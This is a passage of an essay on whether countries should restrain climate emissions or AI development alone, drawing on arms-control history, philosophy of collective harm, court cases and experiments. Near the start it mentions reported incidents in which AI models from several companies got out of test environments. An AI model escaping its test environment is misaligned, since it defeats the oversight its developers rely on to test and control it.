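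On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment. The company also adopted its 14-day waiting period for new models. Forecasters think the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, but it was a larger commercial sacrifice than letting in evaluators. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It is too early to know whether any competitor will do the same.

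### Companies following companies, and states following states

Amodei thinks competition for recruits can lead other companies to follow Anthropic's safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice almost every time, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, and that staying there speeds up the field even though the company is trying to slow it.

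The White House accord gives this theory some support, because it calls for outside evaluators at all six companies and came a little over two weeks after Anthropic promised to admit them. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments, and the public and Congress were demanding action. The companies might therefore have agreed to audits without Anthropic's example, just as neighbouring countries might have adopted carbon prices without copying each other. A company also gives up much less by copying outside audits than by copying a delay.

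None of this is strong evidence about whether China would follow American restraint. Amodei's mechanism depends on employees and customers who can easily change companies, and governments don't compete for them in the same way. More importantly, the American government did not restrain itself. It let companies adopt their own limits but refused to impose any by law, and it tightened its controls on chips. The only restraint China could have reciprocated was voluntary measures by private companies, and a leader of one of those companies wanted to limit China's computing power.

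In November, Xi asked for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules but accepted minimum guardrails and human involvement in military decisions. Xi gave up nothing by asking, so his appeal is weak evidence that China would slow down if America did. But the episode can't confirm that China would press on either, because America hasn't slowed down and there is no response to observe.

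### When rivals follow

The historical cases suggest that what the rival already wanted mattered more than how clearly it could see the restraint.

| Case | What the rival wanted | Could it check? | Did it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | A calmer relationship with Washington | Yes | Yes, by treaty |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | To secure its own scattered warheads | Only in part | Largely |
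| Slave trade, 1807 | To keep trading | Yes | Mostly under payment or force |
| Battleships, 1906 | To reduce Britain's lead | Yes | No |
| Underground tests, 1985 | To keep testing | Mostly | No, until circumstances changed |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | A treaty, but also the weapons | No | In public only |

Verification matters more for whether restraint lasts, as the biological weapons case shows, than for whether a rival follows. Gorbachev followed Bush within eight days, though he couldn't verify most of what Bush had promised. Germany could count British battleships and still built more of its own. If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, as some of their recent statements suggest, American restraint could make it easier for them to act on that fear. If they mainly want to catch up, as Germany did, an American offer that preserves the American lead will look as self-serving to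 them as Britain's did to Germany.

Each country that held back could also have coped if its rivals had not followed. Kennedy had just finished his tests, Nixon had nuclear weapons, and Britain could make up for the battleships it had not built. The United States could likewise cope if China ignored a short American slowdown while the American lead lasts, but not if AI improved so fast near the end of the race that the United States could never recover a few lost months.

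These conclusions are partly circular, because historians judge what a government wanted by what it did. Six cases are also far too few to separate the effects of the rival's aims, verification and cost, and judgments of the cases change over time. Nixon's decision looked like a triumph in 1972 but much less so after Yeltsin's admission. Supporters of disarmament tend to cite Kennedy, while opponents tend to cite the naval race. Even a complete list of cases would overstate the chance of success for a country considering restraint in less favourable conditions, because leaders are most likely to hold back when they already expect the rival to follow or no longer need the weapon.

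*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman 1990) used decades of recorded events, rather than hand-picked cases, to study how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated one another. It found that the three powers often answered cooperation with cooperation, and that a series of friendly moves worked better than an isolated one. This is the best evidence against the blanket claim that one country's restraint never leads others to follow. But most of the events were statements, visits and minor agreements, and a government that returns a friendly visit may still refuse to give up a weapon it wants.

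## Whether it matters that others would do the harm anyway

Even if no rival follows a country's example, its citizens may think it wrong to take part in a serious harm. Opponents of restraint have two replies, which they often treat as one. Morrison argued that his country's share of the harm is too small to matter. Coal exporters say that if they don't sell the coal, someone else will. The exporters' claim is true only if the offset rate is close to 100%, meaning that other sellers would replace nearly all the coal withheld, and this could be true of a large producer as well as a small one.

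### Harms too small to notice

In a 1975 paper, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a village where 100 people sit down to lunch with 100 baked beans each. In one raid, 100 bandits each steal one plateful. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), even though the villagers have lost as much food as before.

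Each bandit in Glover's example took 100 beans, one person's lunch. According to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's act as a fraction of the total harm rather than as zero. Glover also described a "size illusion", in which people move from the truth that a donation won't end a famine to the false belief that it won't help anyone. People can make the same mistake when they move from "our cuts won't stop climate change" to the belief that the cuts won't help anyone.

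In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky discusses a harder case that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. A thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. No single notch makes a difference the victim can feel, but together the notches cause agony. It is less clear here that each torturer does a small part of the harm, because pain that nobody feels hardly seems to be pain. Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks why a torturer whose notch makes no difference should count as part of that set.

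Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the problem to climate change in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He considered a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, just for fun, and found no defensible principle that would oblige an individual not to take it. He argued that global warming would be just as bad if he stayed at home.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the best-known reply. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and orders a new crate each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a shopper who doesn't know how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference between one crate and the next, which means 25 more chickens raised in a factory farm:

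expected harm = 1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The shopper should therefore treat the purchase as if it harmed one chicken. Kagan handles the torturers in a similar way. When asked about pain, the victim says "no" at the lowest setting and "yes" at the highest, so the answer must change somewhere in between. At least one notch makes a difference the victim can feel, and any torturer might be the one who turns it.

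Nefsky replied in 2011 that pain may be vague, with no exact notch at which it gets worse. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. In response to Nefsky, he argued in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that either many notches each make a slight difference or a few make a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases.

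Another objection is that the chance of triggering the harm may be far smaller than Kagan assumes. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so one purchase could in theory trigger 5,000 extra shirts. If the chance of that were 1 in 5,000, the expected effect would be one shirt, as in Kagan's calculation. But sales have never come near 18,000, so the chance is far lower and the expected effect is almost zero.

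Budolfson is right that we can't assume an act's expected effect equals the average effect of all such acts. Kagan himself accepts that a shopper would do no expected harm if she knew exactly how many others would buy and knew that one more purchase would change nothing. Budolfson has extended his argument to greenhouse gases, claiming that nobody is required to do what is both costly and futile. But warming depends on total emissions, so the atmosphere has no slack, like Richard's spare shirts, to absorb an extra tonne. Some damage may come in jumps, for instance if an ice sheet collapses, but nobody knows exactly where those thresholds are, and Kagan's reply depends on that kind of ignorance.

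In *Against Denialism*, Broome (2019) argues that every person's emissions do expected harm. Weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that one Sunday drive will lead to different storms, and different deaths, a few decades later. The drive is about as likely to do good as harm, but on average it does more harm than good because more carbon dioxide makes the climate worse. In *How much harm does each of us do?*, Broome (2021) tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world does very little about climate change, and by about half a year if its response is moderately strong.

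Bakshi's *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (2023) objects that Broome's reasoning would forbid every breath we could skip, since people exhale about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. The obvious answer is that plants recently took that carbon out of the air, so breathing adds almost nothing overall. Bakshi argues that Broome can't give this answer because Broome cares only about whether an act has expected harm. But expected harm depends on how much carbon dioxide an act adds overall, so Broome can give this answer.

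### When the agent is a state

Even if the Sunday driver does nothing wrong, a government is in a different position. Sinnott-Armstrong assumed that governments have a duty to act on climate change, and he thought it better to campaign for new laws than to give up a drive. Bakshi notes that even people who excuse small individual emissions condemn enormous ones. Multiplying Broome's estimates by about 340 million Americans gives a very rough total of 170 million to 2.2 billion years of life lost, which is not an imperceptible harm.

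Smaller countries have a better claim to be like the driver, but any emitter's share looks small if we divide it finely enough. Mainland China has 31 provinces and province-level regions and cities, which on average each emit about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide. If Britain's share of under 1% excused it, the same reasoning would largely excuse each Chinese province, and in the end nobody would be responsible for China's emissions.

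Some moral theories also apply better to states than to drivers. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people who intend to do their part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part changes nothing. Nefsky points out that drivers have no joint project of warming the planet, though they could join one to prevent it. Governments that signed the Paris Agreement have already joined such a project. But Nefsky doubts that membership alone gives anyone a reason to act. She thinks an act must be able to play a significant role in bringing about the outcome. A national emissions cut can do that, unless other countries cancel it out by emitting more.

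### George and the weapons job

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and few job prospects. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory working on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the work will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with greater zeal.

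A consequentialist should tell George to take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would advance more slowly. Glover accepted the principle that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference, but he told people to look for side effects first. For example, George's refusal might encourage other chemists to refuse, and the laboratory would make slower progress if few good chemists were willing to join.

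Williams objected that the theory makes the answer too obvious. It treats George's deepest convictions as one more item to be weighed against his salary, so what he must do with his life depends on the plans of a man he has never met. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do. But he didn't conclude that people should always refuse to do harm. In a companion case, a captain will shoot 20 villagers unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams supposed that Jim should probably shoot.

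Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A hired killer can't excuse himself by proving that his client had another killer waiting, because the victim had a right not to be killed by him in particular. Budolfson similarly says that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the victim would have suffered just as much anyway. On this view, if George declines the job, he does nothing to the weapons' future victims and at most fails to slow down the people who will harm them.

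Chappell takes the opposite view in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). If everyone else is certain to cause the harm, he sees no point in "delusional attempts" to cooperate with them, and he blames those who cause it. Someone who thinks doing harm is especially bad can accept part of this, since most people with that view allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough. If George could keep the laboratory from ever producing a usable weapon, his refusal would look self-indulgent.

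### Full and partial replacement

Most real cases are less clear-cut than George's, because the replacement is incomplete or uncertain. Suppose others take over a share r of an activity that one party gives up, and each unit of theirs does k times as much harm. Then:

harm avoided = own harm × (1 − r × k)

The offset rate is r × k. George's colleague claims that r is one and k is more than one, so refusing makes things worse.

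| Case | r | k | Harm avoided by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keener chemist takes George's job | 100% | 1.5 | −50% |
| An equally keen chemist takes it | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| A coal exporter closes its mines | 56% | 1 | 44% |
| The same, but the replacement coal is 10% dirtier | 56% | 1.1 | 38% |

Fossil fuel exporters often make both halves of the colleague's claim. In 2015 Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister of Australia, said that ending the country's coal exports would not reduce world emissions and might increase them, because Australian coal was cleaner than most. But a closure changes fuel prices too, in the opposite direction to a cut in demand. Other mines produce more, and some buyers burn less coal or switch to something else. If other producers supply a share u of the fuel, a 1% rise in its price leads them to supply e% more, and buyers burn d% less, then:

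r = ue / (ue + d)

With u = 0.8, e = 0.8 and d = 0.5, others replace 56% of the missing coal. Replacement is complete only if buyers burn the same amount at any price. At 56% replacement, the closure would raise emissions only if the replacement coal emitted at least 78% more carbon dioxide for the same energy, and the usual grades of coal differ by much less. Exporters make a better point when they say their customers burn the coal, which makes the exporter more like an arms dealer than a killer. That may lessen their responsibility, but it doesn't show that their restraint would be futile.

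Some AI developers defend their own work with the argument George's colleague makes. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. But George would keep the keener chemist out by taking the only vacancy, whereas an AI company that joins the race leaves its less careful competitors in business.

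Suppose a careless company's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful company's system 5%. If the careful company joins the race with a 30% chance of finishing first, and the first system prevents any others from being built, the risk falls from 10% to 8.5%. If both companies complete their systems and the risks are independent, the total rises to 14.5%. A new competitor may also make the others hurry. So the developer's argument works only if the company displaces less careful competitors or makes them safer, as Amodei hopes to do by getting them to copy Anthropic's practices. Each company also judges its own carefulness, so two rivals can each see themselves as George and the other as the zealot.

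Two countries can likewise use each other as an excuse. Suppose that the United States and China will each build a dangerous system whatever the other does, and that a second system adds no danger. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change nothing, yet if both stopped there would be no catastrophe. Kagan's view gives no objection to either country building its system if that country is certain the other will build one. But on his view a country does wrong if it turns down a workable agreement under which both would stop, because accepting the agreement would prevent the catastrophe.

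### Small shares in court

Most courts that have considered whether a small contribution to climate change excuses a government from acting have said no. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that growing emissions in developing countries, particularly China and India, would probably offset any American cut. The Court replied that a domestic cut would slow the growth of world emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere". It rejected the assumption that a small step can't help because it is small, and observed that governments usually "whittle away" at massive problems (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026, *Eliminating the Foundation*).

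In Massachusetts v. EPA, the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that Massachusetts could sue and that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. It did not order EPA to limit them, but it held that the agency had to base any refusal on the test in the law, whether the gases contribute to dangerous pollution.

The Dutch Supreme Court went further in the *Urgenda* case in December 2019. It upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had pointed out that the country's share of world emissions was very small. The court answered that every country is responsible for its own part, and that every cut leaves more of the remaining carbon budget. On the replacement argument, an appeal court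 had already found in 2018 that the government had not proved that Dutch cuts would lead to higher emissions elsewhere.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in March 2021 that part of the country's climate law was unconstitutional. The law did not specify emissions cuts after 2030 in enough detail, which could have forced drastic limits on young people's freedom later. The court accepted that Germany could not stop climate change alone, but said the state could not escape its duty by pointing to other countries' emissions. Because Germany depends on other countries to act, the court said, it must not give them a reason to hold back. That reasoning relies on the hope that others will follow, for which the evidence is mixed.

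In July 2025 the International Court of Justice concluded, in a non-binding advisory opinion, that states have duties under treaties and general international law to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to take appropriate action, including over fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies, may be acting unlawfully. The court said a state can be responsible for its own contribution even though many others contributed too. But to win compensation, a country would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the unlawful act and its own loss, which could be hard to prove against a small emitter.

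### Replacement in court

Judges have disagreed more about replacement, partly because it depends on evidence about particular markets. In 2016 the Queensland Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the planned Alpha coal mine would not raise world emissions, because power stations would otherwise burn coal from elsewhere. The next year, a federal appeals court in Denver rejected the US government's assumption that other mines would replace all the coal if it refused four leases in Wyoming. The court called the assumption irrational because a smaller supply would raise the price and lower demand. It told officials to redo their analysis but did not cancel the leases.

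In 2019 a court in New South Wales refused permission for the Rocky Hill coal mine because of its emissions and its effects on the landscape and the local community. The judge, Brian Preston, found no proof that other mines would take its place. He also held that an unacceptable harm doesn't become acceptable because someone else might cause it, which is close to Williams's position.

The oil company Shell had more success in The Hague in 2024, when an appeal court overturned an order that it cut its emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, by 45%. One reason was that Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, which another trader would then sell. The court still held that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. The court's point about replacement is convincing for a trader, who doesn't reduce the amount of fuel on the market by leaving it, but much weaker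 for a company that stops producing oil.

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In February 2026 EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and repealed every federal limit on greenhouse gases from vehicles. Its main reason was that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over global climate change. The summary of EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) adds that the limits do not affect the harms identified in 2009 "in any material way". EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the limits "futile" and treats their futility as a separate basis for the repeal.

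Kranz and colleagues report that, in the EPA's modelling, emissions from American vehicles would add 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100. JD Supra's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* explains that the temperature figure is for eliminating all of these emissions. The repealed limits would therefore have prevented less warming.

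Like Morrison's, this argument is that the share is small, not that others would emit the same amount anyway. The share is also less trivial than it sounds. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 0.037°C corresponds to about 82 billion tonnes, more than half of what the world can still emit before it reaches 1.5°C of warming. Twenty-seven sources of that size would together warm the planet by about 1°C, and by EPA's reasoning each would be too small to regulate.

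A small benefit can still cost too much, and EPA also called the costs of its programme "immense". It says the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs. But deciding whether the limits were worth their cost requires putting a value on the warming they would have prevented, and calling them futile does not do that.

Kranz and colleagues think the futility argument conflicts with *Massachusetts v. EPA*. EPA could answer that the Supreme Court made its remarks about small steps when deciding whether the states could sue, not which limits are reasonable. States, cities and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In July 2026 many of them asked the court to pause the case, complaining that EPA had replaced the analysis behind its futility argument after the public commented on the original. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit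 Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their motion and dismisses it as a delaying tactic.

EPA repealed most of its carbon limits for power plants in September, and opponents have challenged that too. By early December the courts had not made a final decision in either dispute, according to *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson 2026).

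## Whether it is unfair to sacrifice alone

Some people accept that cutting emissions or slowing AI would do good, but think it unfair to do so while other countries carry on. Sunak appealed to this feeling when he asked why the British should sacrifice more than others. People easily confuse this objection with the fear that a rival will take advantage and the belief that the sacrifice is pointless, because "why should we, if they won't?" can express any of the three.

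### Hobbes and the fear of becoming prey

The best-known philosophical argument against holding back alone is that it is dangerous. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined people living with no government to protect them. It would be rational for each of them to give up the freedom to attack the others, provided the others gave it up too. But in chapter 15 he warned that anyone who kept his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. He had already written that no one is bound to expose himself in this way.

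Hobbes based his argument on self-preservation rather than fairness, so it excuses a country only from restraint that would leave it exposed. It has some force for AI, if the leading country could use its systems to coerce the others, but hardly any for emissions, since burning less coal doesn't make a country easier to invade. Hobbes also thought that rulers were in less danger than private people with no government to protect them, who may be killed the first time they let their guard down. He compared rulers to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, but said their subjects could still work in safety. A nuclear power that slows one AI programme for six months can still deter an attack with its submarines.

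Hobbes also held that people must want peace even when it is unsafe to be the first to act peacefully, and that anyone who breaks the rules despite having enough assurance that others will keep them is seeking war. A government that relies on Hobbes to reject unilateral restraint therefore has to accept mutual restraint once it can trust the arrangement. Trump did not meet that condition in September 2026, when he cited the American lead, rather than fear of Chinese cheating, as his reason for not cooperating on AI.

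### Changing one thing at a time

An invented case helps to separate the question of whether sacrificing alone is unfair from whether it is dangerous or pointless. Suppose our town and a richer one both pour waste into a river, and villagers downstream die from drinking the water. Cleaning up our waste would cost each of our households £200 a year.

| Situation | Lives we save each year | What the richer town does | Danger to us |
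|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless river | 0, because its waste is deadly enough alone | Refuses to clean up | None |
| Idle neighbour | 100 | Refuses to clean up | None |
| Shared effort | 100 | Cleans up too, saving another 100 | None |
| Hostile neighbour | 100 | Refuses, and will raid us if we spend less on guards | Serious |

Someone who would pay when the neighbour is idle, but not when the effort is hopeless, cares about results. If they would pay beside an idle neighbour but not a hostile one, they fear the danger, as Hobbes did. Comparing the idle neighbour with the shared effort isolates fairness. In both cases our £200 saves the same 100 people and puts us in no danger, so anyone who is more reluctant to pay when the neighbour is idle must be reacting to the unequal burden.

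Many people would probably feel some of that reluctance. But if our town were the only one on the river, most people would say that it should pay £200 per household to stop killing 100 villagers a year. A rich neighbour that refuses to help doesn't increase our bill or make the villagers any less sick, so it is hard to see how its refusal could release us from paying.

The neighbour's wealth matters too. If the neighbour failed to clean up because it was too poor, the burden would be just as unequal, but we would have much less reason to resent it. People seem to dislike the inequality itself less than they dislike a party that can afford to contribute but leaves others to do so.

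Unfairness can still be a reason for acting differently. It gives us a claim against the neighbour, which might justify charging its boats a toll or demanding that it repay part of our costs. If cleaning up cost so much that we were barely obliged to do it even with the neighbour's help, the unfairness of doing it alone could end the obligation. And if we always covered for others, they would have less reason to contribute. But none of this is a complaint against the villagers. The fairness premise is therefore a convincing criticism of countries that refuse to act, but a much less convincing justification for joining them.

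### A fair share, and more than a fair share

The best-known defence of the fairness premise is the philosopher Liam Murphy's *The demands of beneficence* (1993). Murphy proposed that beneficence, the duty to promote other people's good, should not become more demanding as fewer people comply. Suppose ten well-off people could save ten strangers at £100 each, so that a fair share is £100. If five refuse, a principle of producing the best result would require the other five to pay £200 each. Murphy would let them stop at £100, though five strangers would die. According to a review of his later book, *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, he thought the demand to keep giving until it hurts us as much as it helps others seems absurd mainly because it takes no account of other people's failure to give.

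Even Murphy's limit doesn't allow a country to do nothing. Each of the five still owes the first £100, whether or not the others promise to pay. If the world set out to halve its emissions and each country halved its own, China, with 32% of carbon dioxide emissions, would contribute 16 of the 50 percentage points of cuts. If China then refused, the other countries would have to cut their own emissions by 74% to reach the same total. Murphy's principle would still require them to cut 50%, but not 74%. Because Murphy limits the sacrifice rather than the tonnage, they might be able to stop somewhat short of 50% if China's refusal made their cuts more expensive, for instance if their steelmakers lost orders to Chinese mills.

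His principle also concerns helping people, while emissions harm them. A town that poisons a well can't defend itself by saying it has already cut its poison by as much as everybody else was supposed to. A country that builds an AI system it may not be able to control is also closer to that town than to a donor. If so, fair shares matter less in both debates than in a debate about famine relief.

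Other philosophers think that we sometimes have to do more than our share. Suppose two children are drowning and two people are on the bank. One person walks away, and the other saves one child and could easily save the second. Murphy accepted that, on his view, the rescuer has already done enough, and suggested that people who object are really reacting to the callousness of someone who could watch the second child drown. Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), argued that what we owe the person in danger is separate from how we stand towards the others who should have helped. On her view, the rescuer has to save the second child, but has a legitimate grievance and can blame the person who left. Zofia Stemplowska's *Doing more than one's fair share* (2016) also defended a duty to take up the slack.

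David Miller objected that responsibility for the second child stays with the person who walked away. Karnein agreed, but denied that this lets the rescuer leave as well. Chappell argued in *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008) that if we shouldn't have to suffer because of other people's moral failings, neither should those who need help, whose suffering is far worse.

*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, a paper on duties to rescue, combines the two sides. It argues that people who refuse to contribute wrong both those they fail to help and those who have to do their work for them, and it calls the second wrong "burden dumping". The duty to take up slack is also limited, because a rescue can become too demanding to require. This position seems the most plausible of these, because it explains why people who act alone feel badly treated without implying that they should have left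 the child in the water. It doesn't settle how much is too much to require of a country, and a cut of 74% might well be too much.

### Who is being unfair to whom

Whether a grievance about fair shares is justified depends on what the shares are. When the Senate voted in 1997 that developing countries must accept limits too, the average American emitted about seven times as much carbon dioxide as the average person in China. Five years earlier, in a climate convention that the Senate approved, governments had agreed that countries had "common but differentiated responsibilities" and that the developed ones should take the lead. To a Chinese official, Byrd's demand for the same rules for everybody would have looked like the richer town asking the poorer one to pay an equal amount.

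That reply has become weaker as China has grown. The average person there now emits almost 9 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, compared with about 14 in the United States, 4.5 in Britain and 2 in India. Sunak could complain that the Chinese emit twice as much per person as the British, although much of that difference disappears if we count the emissions from making the goods that Britain imports. Morrison could not make the same complaint, because Australia has about 0.3% of the world's people and more than 1% of its emissions.

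Past emissions matter because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. The United States has produced almost a quarter of all carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels, and China about 16%. That is roughly 1,300 tonnes for each person living in the United States today and 200 for each person in China. Defenders of the rich countries object that nobody in 1900 knew about the harm and that people alive today didn't choose what their great-grandparents burned. Starting the count in 1990, when governments did know, answers much of this objection. Since then, China has emitted more than the United States in total, but only about a third as much per person.

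The United States and China can each call the other unfair and cite a figure in support. China emits more in total today and has emitted more since 1990, which supports the American complaint, but the United States has emitted more over the whole of history. Emissions per person support the Chinese complaint whichever starting date we choose. A per-person measure is easier to defend, since having more people doesn't make a country greedier. But China is no longer poor enough to be excused from contributing, and its emissions per person are now above the world average. The American complaint is much weaker when made against India.

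AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget that rich countries have already used up, so the dispute over fairness is mainly about who is ahead. A freeze that applied equally to both countries would preserve the American lead, and Chinese critics find that unfair, as German leaders did when Britain offered equal limits on battleships. American companies have built the most capable systems, and the United States has far more computing power than China. If the burden should fall on those who contribute most to the danger, or on those most able to slow down, the United States should bear more of it on both grounds. Americans who reject this usually say that China can't be trusted with the lead, which may be right, but is an objection about danger rather than fairness.

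### Seeking an agreement, or going first

A country could accept all this and still think its duty is to negotiate. Baylor Johnson (2003) defended a similar view about individuals in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*. In a tragedy of the commons, herders share a pasture, and each gains by adding animals until the grass is gone. Many people think each herder should cut back to the number of animals the pasture could support if everyone did the same. Johnson disagreed, because voluntary restraint can't reasonably be expected to save the pasture, and argued that the herder's duty is to support an agreement that limits everyone.

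Johnson's argument works best for an actual pasture, where the grass one herder's cow leaves uneaten will probably feed someone else's, so the offset rate could be close to 100%. The rate is far lower for an economy-wide emissions cut, so a country's cut can reduce the damage even if it can't prevent climate change. Johnson's positive claim, however, fits countries better than individuals, because the United States or China can do far more to bring about a treaty than a single motorist can.

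Marion Hourdequin replied in 2010 that, as a matter of integrity, people who call for limits on emissions should try to live by what they ask of others. Hourdequin also questioned the picture of herders who each decide alone, drawing on the Confucian view that relationships make people who they are, so one person's conduct can change what others are willing to do. Johnson then accepted that people should make limited reductions to support the larger aim, but not that they must cut to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did so. He worried that attention to personal sacrifice would distract people from seeking an agreement. Hourdequin answered in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011) that unilateral reductions also communicate something, and can change a collective problem so that it becomes easier to solve.

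Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether rivals follow, and the historical record on that is mixed. Integrity matters whether or not rivals follow, because a government that proposes a treaty while expanding the activity it wants to limit gives others a reason to doubt its motives. Chinese commentators similarly doubted an American company's appeal for a slower pace because the company also wanted to widen the American lead. A modest first step would fit both views, since Johnson allows limited reductions that serve the search for an agreement.

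Aaron Maltais's *Failing International Climate Politics and the Fairness of Going First* (2014) applied the question to states. Maltais argued that the most plausible way to end the delays in climate negotiations was for economically powerful states to cut emissions quickly at home and show that people could still prosper. He admitted that the costs and risks of going first could be very large, but thought it could still be fair to oblige these states to bear them.

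One reason to agree with Maltais is that if nobody will move without an example, somebody has to go first, and the country that can best bear the risk is a reasonable choice. Past emissions are another reason to choose the same countries. His argument is weaker for a small or poor state, whose example fewer governments would notice. It also depends on others being able to follow the example. If a rich country could cut emissions only by paying enormous subsidies, poorer governments might conclude that they should wait.

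By the same reasoning, it would be up to the United States to go first on AI, but it would need to show other governments something different, that a country can slow down without losing its security. A short slowdown could show this while the American lead lasts, but a long one might show that a country loses its security by slowing down.

### Why people dislike being the only one

Economists can observe something close to the idle neighbour in the laboratory. In Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's public goods game, half of the students gave more when others did, and another 14% did so up to a point and then gave less. A token in the common fund helped the other players equally whatever they gave, so these students weren't responding to how much good their money did. Giving also put no one in danger. Their behaviour is therefore some evidence that they disliked unequal burdens, though they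 may also have looked to the others to learn what a normal contribution was.

The students tended to give slightly less than others, which helps explain why cooperation decays when people play repeatedly. If everyone starts by giving 10 tokens and then gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to about 3 tokens after five more rounds. This can happen even if nobody is selfish, as long as each person aims a little below the average.

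People also seem to mind a loss more when another person causes it. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004), Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser let players either take a safe 10 points each for themselves and a partner, or let the partner decide. The partner could then choose 15 points each, or 22 for himself and 8 for the player. On average, players would trust the partner only if the chance of the fair outcome was slightly above 50%. When a random draw decided instead, with the same payoffs, they accepted a chance of about a third. They seem to have wanted better odds from a partner because they wanted to avoid being betrayed.

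But people who say they fear exploitation may just want to keep their money. Robyn Dawes and colleagues tested this in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), using groups in which everyone received a bonus if enough members paid in. In some groups, contributors got their money back if too few members paid, which removed the risk of paying for nothing. In others, everyone had to pay once enough members had volunteered, which made free-riding impossible. Contributions rose little in the first case and much more in the second. The temptation to free-ride thus seems to have mattered more than the fear of being exploited, at least when only a few dollars were at stake.

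These experiments explain why "nobody should go alone" is so persuasive, but a feeling isn't a moral principle just because it is common. The experiments also involve individuals spending their own money, whereas a government decides for millions of people who may disagree with their leaders.

### What citizens say about climate policy

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), by Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, covered the United States and 25 other countries. It found few strict conditional cooperators, people who want their country to restrain its use of fossil fuels if and only if others do the same. There was much more support for putting pressure on polluters in other ways, such as economic sanctions or public shaming, especially if the polluter was breaking a treaty.

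Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer, in *How robust is public support for unilateral climate policy?* (2015), likewise found in survey experiments that support for acting alone was fairly robust. *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (2019), by Liam Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, reports experiments in China and the United States suggesting that support for the agreement would survive other countries' failure to meet their targets.

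Citizens do care what other countries do, however. For *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of possible climate agreements. People preferred agreements that cost less, included more countries and shared the costs in ways they thought fair. These results don't conflict with those of Tingley and Tomz, because someone can prefer that other countries take part and still be willing to act without them. But they do suggest that a government acting alone has less public support when people have to pay.

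People may also underestimate one another. Peter Andre and colleagues, in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69% would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, but on average people thought only 43% of their compatriots would. People who expected more of others were also more willing to give. A conditional cooperator who believes the lower figure may hold back because of that mistake, and so help make the low estimate look right.

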